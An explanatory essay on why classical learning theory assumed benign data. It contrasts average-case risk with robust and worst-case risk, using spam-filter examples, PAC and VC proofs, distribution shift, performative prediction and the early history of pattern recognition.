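# Why classical learning algorithms assumed a benign environment: average-case error and worst-case attack

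## Average error and worst-case error

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples. Most learning algorithms pick the rule with the smallest average error on data from the same source as the examples. This is a sensible aim in a benign environment, where nobody chooses the data to make the rule fail. Adversarial machine learning studies settings where an attacker chooses data for that purpose. It grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, and it replaces average error with some form of worst-case error.

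Suppose a spam filter wrongly passes 1% of spam when its makers test it on randomly chosen spam. A spammer gets a copy of the filter, writes 500 variants of his advertisement, and runs them all through it. If the variants fare like random spam, he can expect about five to pass, and the chance that none does is below 1%. In practice, the number could be well above or below five because variants of one advertisement resemble each other, but he can keep rewriting until something passes. He then mails a variant that passed a million times. The filter passes every copy, so its error on his mail is 100%, while its error on random spam is still 1%.

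### Risk

The 1% is an estimate of a quantity that learning theory calls risk. To define it we need a distribution, which here means a fixed source of examples: it gives every possible pair of an input x (a message) and a correct label y ("spam" or "not spam") some probability. We also need a loss, a number for how bad a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on an example that comes at random from the distribution:

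R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the probability of a mistake, and "average-case error" is another name for it.

Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because nobody knows the distribution. What the learner has is a training set, the examples from which the algorithm chooses its model, and usually a test set, further examples that the designers hold back to check the result. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, states the standard way round the problem. Replace the risk by the average loss on the n training examples,

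R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

and choose the model that makes this smallest. The method is empirical risk minimisation, and it covers a lot of older statistics too: Vapnik counts least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data, as an instance. With enough examples, and a set of candidate models that is not too rich, a low average on the training set implies a low risk.

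That implication depends on the assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that every training and test example comes from the same distribution and no example influences which one comes next. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), the distribution can be anything, and it can include wrong labels, such as emails that someone files as spam by mistake. But it must stay fixed over time, and the sampling must be independent, which the paper calls a rather strong assumption. Independent sampling can fail even without an adversary. In drug discovery, for example, testing a compound is expensive, so chemists hand-pick the few they test, and the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

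Even where the assumption holds, a low risk describes the average over inputs and reveals very little about any particular one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) notes that a model with a low expected loss "may perform arbitrarily poorly on any given data point". Such points are rare when inputs arrive by chance, but the sender in the example searched for one.

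### Robust risk

The most common way to bring an attacker into the definition is to let him alter each input before the model sees it. Write A(x) for the allowed set, the altered inputs that he may substitute for x. Robust risk is the same expectation as before, with a maximum inside it:

R_rob(f) = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Suppose a filter misses one of 100 random spam messages, and that 30 of the 99 it catches would have got through with some permitted rewording. On this sample, the risk is 1% and the robust risk is 31%.

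Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula the standard objective for neural networks. They worked with images and mostly let A(x) contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. The formula is attractive because a robust risk close to zero means that hardly any input has an allowed alteration that fools the model, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) points out that robust risk reduces to ordinary risk, the average-case error, when the adversary cannot change the input and A(x) contains only x itself.

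Robust risk depends on which inputs A(x) includes. The correct label has to stay the same across the set, or a right answer could be counted as an error, so Uesato and colleagues keep ε small. For spam, the natural set is enormous because it includes any message that still delivers the advertisement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that spammers who hide text in pictures build the picture from scratch, with no original message to stay close to. A filter could have a low robust risk for small edits and still be useless against these spammers.

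Definitions also vary, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) says that none is universally accepted. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), which studies models that predict a number, says that an attacker must know both the fitted model and the true relationship between x and y to find the maximum. An attacker who knows neither, and has no data from which to estimate them, will usually do less damage than the formula allows, so robust risk is then better read as an upper limit on the harm than as a prediction of it.

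### Threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues break it into parts. The attacker may want any mistake (an untargeted attack) or one specific mistake (a targeted attack). He may know everything about the model (the white-box case) or only be able to send inputs and see the outputs (the black-box case). He can choose from some range of inputs. Either he or the defender moves first, and the order matters a great deal because a defender who has already seen the attack can train on it. The spammer above wants one specific mistake, which is for the filter to label an advertisement "not spam". He has a full copy of the filter, can write anything that still advertises his product, and moves after the filter is fixed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in much the same way in its taxonomy of the field, by the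 attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs.

Two kinds of attack recur throughout. In evasion, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the trained model fails in the way he wants. For example, a spammer might open a thousand email accounts and mark his own mail as "not spam" in all of them.

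### How an attacker breaks the i.i.d. assumption

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", challenges the assumptions of independence and identical distribution separately in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a lecture to a security workshop.

Unusual inputs violate the assumption that training and test data are identically distributed. His main example is a stop sign that researchers altered so that a vision system would misread it. The training distribution did not include such signs, so an error rate measured on ordinary signs does not apply to them. He adds an example of his own, a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. His family could tell that it was fruit and guessed apple, but a state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material".

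Repetition breaks "independent". An attacker can search until he finds one input that the model gets wrong and then send that input every time. Goodfellow calls this the test set attack, and the striking thing about it is how little it asks of the attacker. He needs no altered inputs and no mathematics. The mistake can be a perfectly ordinary example, of the kind that every imperfect model has in its test results. (Gilmer and colleagues use the same name for something slightly weaker, an attacker who submits an unaltered random input and hopes for an error.)

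The arithmetic is in Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*. If the model errs at rate r, an attacker who tries random inputs needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. If he can send m inputs in all, his overall success rate is about

(m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow calculates this for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. If a classifier has a 2% error rate, an attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake. The attacker then repeats that mistake for the remaining 9,950 inputs, which brings the error rate to 99.51%, including the try that found the mistake. The classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000 to keep the error rate under attack to 5% over the same 10,000 inputs. For any ordinary error rate above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

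Gilmer and colleagues think a more accurate model is harder to attack this way. They criticise a number of published defences for raising the error rate on unaltered test data, which makes the defended models more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended one. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) doubts that the loss of accuracy makes a model less secure. Its own classifier for photographs of house numbers reached about 90.4% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for the best systems. It argues that designers know this figure beforehand and can plan for it, and that they should worry instead about behaviour in use that differs from what they measured. The formula gives roughly 10 tries at the lower accuracy and 77 at the higher, so Gilmer and colleagues are right that accuracy helps, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker who plans to send a million messages.

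The consequences of a failed try matter far more. Goodfellow (2019) imagines an intruder who wants a face recognition system at a guarded door to mistake him for an employee. If he has to test his disguises at the door, he risks arrest with each failure, so a low error rate is a real deterrent. If the system is on sale, he can buy one and test his disguises at home. He also needs the system to make a specific mistake, which is less likely than a mistake of any kind. As a rough guide, Goodfellow divides the error rate r by the number of possible answers, so with ten classes and a 2% error rate, the expected number of tries rises from 50 to 500. For a speech recogniser, where the answer is a whole sentence, there are so many possible answers that this simple attack fails.

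### Three meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" is common throughout the literature on learning, even in work that involves no attacker, and its meaning varies.

The worst case can mean the worst distribution. Vapnik's bounds on the gap between empirical risk and risk hold for every distribution, so in this sense the classical theory was a worst-case theory from the start. But the distribution is fixed before sampling begins, and training and test data are both drawn from it at random, so the guarantee is still about average error. Some authors also consider the worst test distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, which is a much more hostile assumption because training and test data no longer match. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* shows that a standard form of robust risk equals a worst case of this kind when distance is measured by the furthest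 that any single example has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

"Worst case" can also mean the worst input, and robust risk is only partly worst case in this sense, because the adversary picks the worst alteration but chance picks the message he alters. Goodfellow (2019) calls this mixture of expectation and maximum "expectimax" and says that it is not truly worst case. Uesato and colleagues define the true worst case as the highest loss on any input that the distribution can produce. With a 0-or-1 loss, this is 100% if the model gets even one possible input wrong, so a good filter with one mistake scores the same as a terrible one. With a more finely graded loss, computing it would require searching the whole space of inputs and knowing the right answer for each, which is what the model was supposed to learn. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat robust risk as a substitute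 that can be approximated, and as a lower bound on the true worst case. For the filter with 100 test messages, the average error is 1%, the robust risk is 31%, and the worst-case error, which applies when the sender chooses his own starting message, is 100%.

Finally, the worst case can mean the worst sequence of examples. An adversary chooses the examples one at a time, instead of drawing them from a distribution, and may look at the model's earlier answers before choosing the next. In online learning, where a model updates after every example, theorists prove bounds on the total number of mistakes over any such sequence, usually relative to the best fixed rule in hindsight.

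The test set attack, a very crude attack by sequence, works because an ordinary model stops learning after release. Making the model's answers random does not prevent it. Once the attacker has found an input for which the right answer is not the most likely one, repeating that input gives an error rate of at least 50%. Goodfellow (2019) suggests a model that keeps changing while in use. His toy version stores every input and gives no answer for any it has seen before, which stops plain repetition, but he does not offer it as a practical filter. A legitimate newsletter also arrives many times, and a spammer can add a few random characters to each copy. An attacker who has a copy of the model can beat it more directly by finding a different mistake for each message he wants to send.

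## What the classical guarantee promises

The best-known account of when low training error implies low risk goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) and is now called the probably approximately correct (PAC) model. Its guarantee holds for any fixed source of data. In simple cases the proof takes only a few lines, but an attacker can invalidate the two that depend on the i.i.d. assumption.

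### Valiant's model

Valiant studied programs that take a list of true-or-false facts and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an animal with certain features is an elephant. The learner sees examples of elephants, whose relative frequencies are "determined arbitrarily by nature". In some of his results, the learner may also ask an oracle, perhaps a human expert, about inputs it chooses.

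*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the version that is standard today. There is a set of possible inputs, a distribution D over them, and a target function f that assigns each input its correct label. The learner is given a class of functions that contains f, but not D or f itself. It receives labelled examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn independently from D, and returns a hypothesis h, its best guess at f. The error of h, which is its risk under the 0-or-1 loss, is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input x drawn from the same D.

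The user sets two numbers. One is e, the largest error he will accept, and the other is d, the chance he will accept of getting something worse. An algorithm is a PAC learner for the class if, for every D and every f in the class, it returns a hypothesis with error at most e with probability at least 1 − d. Servedio explains why the definition needs both. To get f exactly right, a learner might have to see every possible input, because any input it has not seen could be a rare exception. And even a good learner may be unlucky and get an unrepresentative sample. (Valiant also required the algorithm to run in a reasonable time, which is the hard part of much later research but makes no difference to the argument here.)

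An example from Valiant shows why such a guarantee can hold for any distribution. An urn contains a huge number of marbles of S types, and we want a sample that includes the types of at least 99% of the marbles. His bound shows that 200 × (S + ln 100) random draws are enough, with probability above 99%, whatever the frequencies of the types. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. Common types turn up in the sample, and the missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn, so they hardly matter if later marbles are also drawn at random, but they matter a great deal if an opponent picks the next one.

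### The proof for a finite class

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give a short proof for a class H with a finite number |H| of hypotheses. Suppose f is in H, and the learner returns any hypothesis in H that labels all m training examples correctly. A hypothesis is bad if its error is above e. The learner fails only if some bad hypothesis labels all m examples correctly.

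1. Take one bad hypothesis. It mislabels a random input from D with probability above e. The training inputs also come from D, so it gets any one training example right with probability below 1 − e. **This line uses the assumption that training and test inputs have the same distribution.**
2. It therefore gets all m examples right with probability below (1 − e)^m. **This line uses independence, without which we could not multiply the probabilities.**
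3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The chance that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| × (1 − e)^m.
4. Since 1 − e is at most exp(−e), the total is at most |H| × exp(−em). To bring this down to d, take logarithms and solve for m:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − d that every bad hypothesis makes at least one mistake on the training set. When this happens, the hypothesis the learner returns has error at most e.

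One example is the class of conjunctions over 100 Boolean (true-or-false) variables, which are rules such as "x₃ is true and x₁₇ is false and x₆₀ is true". A conjunction can require each variable to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3^100 of them, or about 5 × 10^47. If e and d are both 0.01, then ln|H| is 109.9 and ln(1/d) is 4.6, and dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 11,450 examples. The probability that any one bad hypothesis fits all of those examples is at most about 2 × 10^−50, and these probabilities add up to at most about 1% over the whole class.

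Finding a conjunction that fits the data is also easy. Servedio describes an elimination algorithm that starts with all 200 possible requirements, including contradictory ones, and removes every requirement that some positive example violates. The remaining requirements form the hypothesis.

Raising confidence by lowering d from 1% to one in a million adds only about 920 examples. Improving accuracy takes many more because m grows in proportion to 1/e. An error of 0.01% would take over a million examples.

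### Infinite classes

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. Its weights can take infinitely many values, so counting hypotheses fails. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had dealt with this problem in Moscow well before Valiant's paper. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) traces statistical learning theory to a three-page note they published in 1968, and Bottou thinks their motive was clearly the design of learning algorithms. The full proofs followed in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971).

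They started from the law of large numbers, by which the observed error rate of one fixed classifier approaches its true error rate as the sample grows. This is not enough for a learner, which picks its classifier after looking at the data and may pick one that was merely lucky. It needs the observed and true rates to be close for every classifier in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of classifiers with the number of different ways in which the class can label r points. A single cut-off on a line can label r points in only r + 1 ways, out of 2^r conceivable ones. They proved that a class either can produce all 2^r labellings for every r, or can produce at most r^n + 1 for some fixed n. In the second case, the probability that any classifier's observed and true error rates differ by more than g, after m examples, is at most

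4 × (number of labellings of 2m points) × exp(−g²m/8)

The exponential shrinks faster than the number of labellings grows, so the probability goes to zero. The bound applies to every classifier in the class, including those that make mistakes in training, so it is useful even when no classifier fits the data perfectly.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is two, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. For linear classifiers with n features it is n + 1. Blumer and colleagues showed that, apart from trivial cases and a technical condition, a class is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. By their formula, about 836,000 examples are enough for a linear classifier with 100 features,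 again with e and d at 0.01 and assuming that some linear classifier is perfectly accurate. The assumptions about the data are the same as for a finite class.

### What a 1% error leaves open

One hundred bits have 2^100 possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the distribution D makes them all equally likely, a hypothesis with an error of 1% can be wrong on about 10^28 of them, and an attacker needs only one of those.

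More training data will not close a gap of this size. To rule out an error on even one input under this distribution, e would have to be below 1/2^100. The formula then gives about 1.5 × 10^32 examples, more than 100 times the number of possible inputs.

The 10^28 is an upper bound, and many learners will do much better. But even a learner with a far lower error can fail completely against an attacker. Suppose the target is a conjunction of 20 conditions that together mark a certain kind of fraud, and inputs are again uniform. About one input in a million meets all 20 conditions, so the chance is roughly 99% that the 11,450 training examples contain no fraud. In that case, the elimination algorithm has no positive examples and strikes nothing from its original contradictory list. No input can satisfy that list, so the rule answers "no" to everything. Its error is about one in a million, which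 is 10,000 times better than the user asked for, but it is wrong on every input from a fraudster who sends only fraudulent ones.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, use a version of the model that prevents this failure. They give positive and negative examples separate distributions and require a low error on each, so with e at 1% the learner would have to catch at least 99% of fraud as it ordinarily occurs. The learner can still miss rare kinds of fraud. Kearns and Li note that some examples may be extremely unlikely to appear in training and that, intuitively, the hypothesis may "ignore" them because they add negligible error. They give this as a reason the PAC requirement is less demanding than it looks, and they are right for random inputs. The adversary in their paper corrupts a share of the training examples, but they still measure error on the clean distributions.

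Valiant wanted teacher and learner to agree on an overwhelming fraction of "natural inputs", and he thought their behaviour on unnatural ones was irrelevant. He saw this as an advantage because nobody would have to describe all possible worlds to define a concept. He even suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. This is a reasonable view of what people mean by "elephant", but it is dangerous for a fraud detector because an unnatural input that gets through is as useful to a fraudster as a natural one.

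Valiant's original definition included one worst-case guarantee that the standard version drops. The learned program must never answer "yes" when the right answer is "no", on any input. The elimination algorithm meets this guarantee because it removes a requirement only when a truly positive example violates it, so the requirements of the true rule always stay on the list. This stops an intruder who needs a wrong "yes" to open a door, but not a spammer who needs a wrong "no" to get past a filter. The guarantee also depends on the true rule being a conjunction and on every training label being correct. Valiant included it only because the classes in his paper happened to allow it, and he noted that errors in both directions may be acceptable elsewhere.

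The PAC guarantee also doesn't limit how easy the mistakes are to find. Blumer and colleagues use the example of learning what counts as a man of "medium build", defined as between 150 and 185 pounds and between 5'4" and 6'0". Their learner plots weight against height and draws the smallest box that contains all the positive examples it has seen. By their formula, about 2,400 examples give an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. All the mistakes lie in the narrow strips between the learner's box and the true one, so anyone who knows the method can look for them just inside the true limits.

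### Any distribution, but fixed in advance

Theorists call the model "distribution-free" because the guarantee holds for every D. The term can suggest that the guarantee also covers attackers, since their inputs also have some distribution.

The classical guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the distribution before training and doesn't change it afterwards. Even if he chooses the worst possible distribution, the bound holds as long as the learner trains on examples from it. Blumer and colleagues use a hostile distribution of this kind to show that every learner needs a minimum number of examples. For example, suppose one input has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and the target is one of two functions that agree on the common input and differ on the rare one. With fewer than about 456 examples, there is more than a 1% chance that the learner never sees the rare input and has to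 guess which function is the target.

Kearns and Li call the distributions "fixed but arbitrary", and "fixed" is the important word for security. In the theorem, D is fixed first, then the sample is drawn, and then the learner returns h. For every D, the learner will probably return an h with low error on that D. Safety from an attacker who has seen h would require that the learner probably return a single h with low error on every D. An h that makes even one mistake cannot have low error on every D, as Goodfellow's test set attack shows.

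An attacker who replaces the input distribution after training invalidates the first line of the proof. A bad hypothesis was likely to fail in training because the training inputs came from the same distribution that defined its error. Under a new distribution, a hypothesis can be wrong on every input even if it made no mistakes in training. The second line concerns only the training sample, so the attacker invalidates it by poisoning the training data.

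### Ordinary shift

Distributions also change for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learns from the mail of a group of current users and then has to work for a new user, whose mail is different. They prove a bound on the error in the new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

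new error ≤ old error + gap + λ

The gap measures how much old and new mail differ, based on how often classifiers in the class disagree with each other. For any two classifiers, we compare their rate of disagreement on old mail with their rate on new mail, and the gap is the largest difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both kinds of mail, and we can't expect training on old mail alone to work. If the old error is 1%, the gap is 3% and λ is 1%, the filter will be wrong on at most 5% of the new user's mail.

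This bound is useful because a defender can estimate the gap without labels, from a sample of old mail and a sample of new mail. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related measure by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier does badly, the distributions are close for practical purposes.

The inequality holds for any two distributions, including one that an attacker chooses after seeing the filter, but it is uninformative against such an attacker. Suppose the true rule belongs to the class, so that λ is zero, and the attacker sends only copies of one message that the filter wrongly passes. The filter and the true rule disagree on 1% of the old mail and 100% of the attacker's mail, so the gap is at least 99%, and the bound allows an error of 100% on the new mail. Suppose instead that the attacker's message makes up 1% of all mail and the rest is as before.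 The gap is then at most 1%, and the bound limits the overall error to 2%, but every copy of the attacker's message still gets through. Estimating the gap also requires a sample of the new mail, which the defender cannot get until the attack has begun.

### Data that responds to the classifier

An attacker's mail depends on which filter the company trained, whereas under ordinary shift the new user's mail does not. Other data can depend on a model too, often without hostile intent. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, and measure the model's error on D(θ) instead of on a fixed D. They say this dependence "defeats traditional theory for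 risk minimization". The learner trained on data that arose under the previous model, but its own model will be used on different data.

The usual response is to keep retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues show when that works. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, an event happens to 70% of a group when nobody predicts it, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the real rate by a fifth of a point. A model trained on old data predicts 70%, which pushes the real rate to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and the rate becomes 74.8%. The prediction and the rate settle at 75%, where the prediction matches the rate it helps to produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and if a small change in the model changes the data little enough. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining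 may never settle.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, say that machine learning neglected feedback, in which the data change in response to the model, because the field grew out of a "static perspective of pattern recognition". In practice, a system often faces both feedback and shifts with outside causes, such as the season or a new policy. A spam filter, for example, faces holiday greetings every December as well as spammers who rewrite their advertisements to get past it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both kinds of change, with a weight in each round for how much each contributes.

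*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, counts adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction. The definition fits because the attacker's inputs depend on the model, but the reassuring results about retraining require conditions that an attacker can easily violate. If a small update to a spam filter blocks a spammer's one successful message, he may switch all his mail to a completely different one, so a small change in the model causes a large change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data distribution. But a spammer who keeps testing an unchanged filter may find a better message next month.

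## Why learning algorithms were built to minimise average error

The designers of early learning algorithms could have chosen a worst-case objective. Statisticians already had one, but many had rejected it for reasons that also applied to recognising letters or speech. Designers later found that average error is much easier to measure and to train on, and from the late 1980s they competed to reduce it.

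### Wald's two criteria

According to Hardt and Recht's machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Abraham Wald formalised classification in 1939 as making the best decision when a known probabilistic model generates the data. During the 1940s he extended this to a general theory, which he collected in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In this theory, someone has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and every combination of action and state has a loss.

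For example, a warehouse owner has to decide whether to hire a night watchman. The watchman costs $100 a night and would put out any fire before it did damage. Without him, a fire costs $5,000.

| | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Watchman | $100 | $100 |
| No watchman | $0 | $5,000 |

One way to choose is to pick the action with the lowest average loss, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. The average weights each loss by the probability of its state. If a fire breaks out on one night in 1,000, going without a watchman costs $5 a night on average and hiring him costs $100, so the owner doesn't hire him.

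The other way is minimax, which does not use the probabilities. The owner finds the largest loss in each row, $100 and $5,000, and chooses the action whose largest loss is smaller. He therefore hires the watchman, and in the long run pays 20 times as much as he needs to.

This is why many statisticians thought minimax too pessimistic. The two actions have equal average losses when the chance of a fire is 2%, so the minimax owner behaves like someone who expects a fire at least every 50 nights, even if his records show one every three years or one in a century. L. J. Savage, a leading critic, suggested comparing regrets instead of losses, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best action in hindsight. Minimising the largest regret is often less pessimistic, but here that regret is $100 with the watchman and $4,900 without him, so the owner still hires him. As a compromise, Hodges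 and Lehmann proposed in 1952 to minimise the average loss among the options whose worst loss stays under some limit.

Wald had described the problem as a game against Nature. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it might be reasonable to act as if it did when nobody knows what it will choose. His critics could reply that people usually know something about the probabilities, as they do for fires.

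If the threat is a burglar instead of a fire, however, the same table supports minimax. A burglar who watches the building comes on the nights when nobody guards it. If the owner dismisses the watchman because burglaries have been rare, his average loss may rise from the $5 he calculated to near $5,000. The argument for minimising average loss depends on the probabilities staying the same whatever the owner decides.

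Pattern recognition, the field that became modern machine learning, drew on this theory early. C. K. Chow's 1957 paper *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* has Wald's term "decision functions" in its title. The paper is listed in the *'Highleyman's AI' directory*, an online bibliography of early character recognition. Anyone who learned the subject from Wald's book also met minimax there, so the pioneers probably knew of an alternative when they chose to use averages.

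### Nature and willing users

By this reasoning, the average was the right choice for most early tasks. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and used it to collect 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers. None of the writers had a reason to make a letter that a machine would misread. If a machine that reads handwriting sorts a million envelopes and misreads 1% of them, clerks have 10,000 envelopes to re-sort, and the one with the strangest handwriting takes no more work than any other. The post office cares about the total number of errors, which is the average multiplied by a million.

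In speech recognition, cooperation was an explicit condition. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on speech understanding in 1971. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, lists its requirements as a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, a quiet room and "cooperative speakers" of General American dialect. The systems had to keep semantic errors, misunderstandings that would lead to the wrong action, below 10%. A later DARPA programme produced TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Its makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or unusual speech, but left those recordings off the published disc.

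This explanation doesn't cover every early use of statistical prediction. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on statistical methods for predicting the path of enemy aircraft, and a pilot under fire has good reason to fly unpredictably. Much earlier, in 1692, the English government was selling life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies, at 14 times the yearly payment whatever the buyer's age. Hardt and Recht point out that this was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Even a flat price that was right for the average citizen would have lost money, because people choose whether to buy, and the young get the best bargain. The astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau to work out a price for each age, which removes the advantage of buying young.

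DARPA later used contests scored on average accuracy for fingerprint recognition, speaker identification and automatic target recognition, according to David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). In such tasks, a criminal may not want the system to recognise his voice, and an army camouflages its tanks. Benign data therefore explain why designers began with average error, but not why they kept it for tasks like these.

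### An adversary without limits

A designer who did worry about opponents would have got little help from the simplest worst-case criterion, the loss on the worst of all possible inputs. Under this criterion, a filter that makes a single mistake has an error of 100%. The criterion can even rank useless classifiers above good ones. A program that tosses a coin for every message has an expected error of 50% on each, so its worst-case error is also 50%, which is lower than that of a filter that misjudges one message in a billion. The criterion doesn't measure progress either, because if a designer finds 1,000 mistakes and fixes 999 of them, the filter's worst-case error is still 100%.

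This argument rules out a worst-case criterion in which the adversary can send anything without penalty, but it doesn't rule out other worst-case criteria. When the designer limits what the adversary can do, as in robust risk, different classifiers get different scores again. Someone then has to decide which alterations to allow, which is hard without a real attacker to study, and the people who built letter-reading machines around 1960 had none.

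### What a test can measure

A random test measures an average well. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 random inputs. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.03%. (A handy approximation for n clean tests is 3/n.) The number of possible inputs makes no difference. Highleyman's scanner produced images of 12 by 12 black or white points, which allows about 2 × 10^43 different images, and 10,000 tests still give the same bound.

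The same failure-free test result gives no bound on the error for the worst input. If the classifier fails on only one input, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn, 10,000 random tests will miss it 99.999% of the time, and even a billion tests will miss it 37% of the time. A designer who has seen no failures therefore can't tell whether any exist.

Average error also makes it easy to compare models. Hardt and Recht explain that the gap between measured and true error on a fresh test set of n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If we test k models, all fixed before anyone looks at the test data, the largest gap grows only in proportion to √(log k). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the measured error of one model is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true error. For 1,000 models, the margin is 2.3 points. One test set can therefore rank many models if their error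 rates differ by more than this margin.

Researchers can also learn about a classifier through proof instead of random testing. Valiant, for example, proved that his program would never wrongly answer "yes" on any possible input. Such proofs need a simple model and strong assumptions about the true rule, whereas a test needs only labelled examples and works on any model. Maximum error is hard to measure by sampling, which was a good practical reason to report averages but not a reason to believe that the maximum was small.

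### What training can use

Averages have a similar advantage in training. Many learning algorithms improve a model by following a gradient, which is a list of how fast the loss changes as each of the model's adjustable numbers changes. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients on the separate examples, so we can estimate it from a few examples or even one.

Suppose we want a single number w to predict how long a delivery takes, and five past deliveries took 10, 20, 20, 30 and 120 minutes. If the loss for a delivery of y minutes is (w − y)², its slope is 2(w − y). At w = 0, the five slopes are −20, −40, −40, −60 and −240. Their average is −80, so we should increase w to reduce the average loss. If we pick one delivery at random, its slope may be far from −80, but its expected value is exactly −80. A step based on one delivery therefore goes in the right direction on average,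 and it takes the same amount of computation whether we have five deliveries on record or five million.

This method is stochastic gradient descent, which Hardt and Recht call the workhorse of modern machine learning. They count the Perceptron, one of the earliest learning machines, as an instance of it. Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron in 1957 to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. Whenever it misclassified an image, it adjusted the weights on its pixels a little.

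If we want to reduce the largest loss instead, we need the slope for the 120-minute delivery, which is −240. A random pick selects that delivery only one time in five, and averaging repeated picks gives −80 again. We have to compute all the losses to learn which is the largest, so five million deliveries require five million computations before each step. To find the worst of all possible inputs, including those nobody has recorded, we would have to search the whole input space.

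The largest loss is also very sensitive to errors in the data. Predicting the mean minimises the average squared loss, while predicting the midpoint between the shortest and longest times minimises the largest loss. Suppose 5,000 deliveries ranged from 10 to 30 minutes, and a clerk typed 120 for one that took 12. The error would raise the mean by just over a second and the midpoint from 20 minutes to 65.

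Both problems are less serious for robust risk, which is still an average over examples. The designer can still pick examples at random, and only has to search for the worst allowed alteration of each one. That search may not work well in practice, but the computation it takes for each example depends on the alterations and the model, not on the size of the training set.

Updates that take little computation can also come with worst-case guarantees. Soon after Rosenblatt invented the Perceptron, theorists proved a limit on how many mistakes it can make on any sequence of examples that some linear rule classifies perfectly, even one chosen by an opponent. But the limit covers only the mistakes it makes while it is still learning.

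### The held-out test set

Highleyman and Kamentsky tried a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs on their characters and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed it to him on punch cards. Bledsoe then trained his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10, which Hardt and Recht think may be the first use of a split between training and test data. His error rate was about 60%. Chow, who also received a copy, used the same split and reached 41.7%. A group at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error rate to 31.7%, while people misread 15.7% of the characters.

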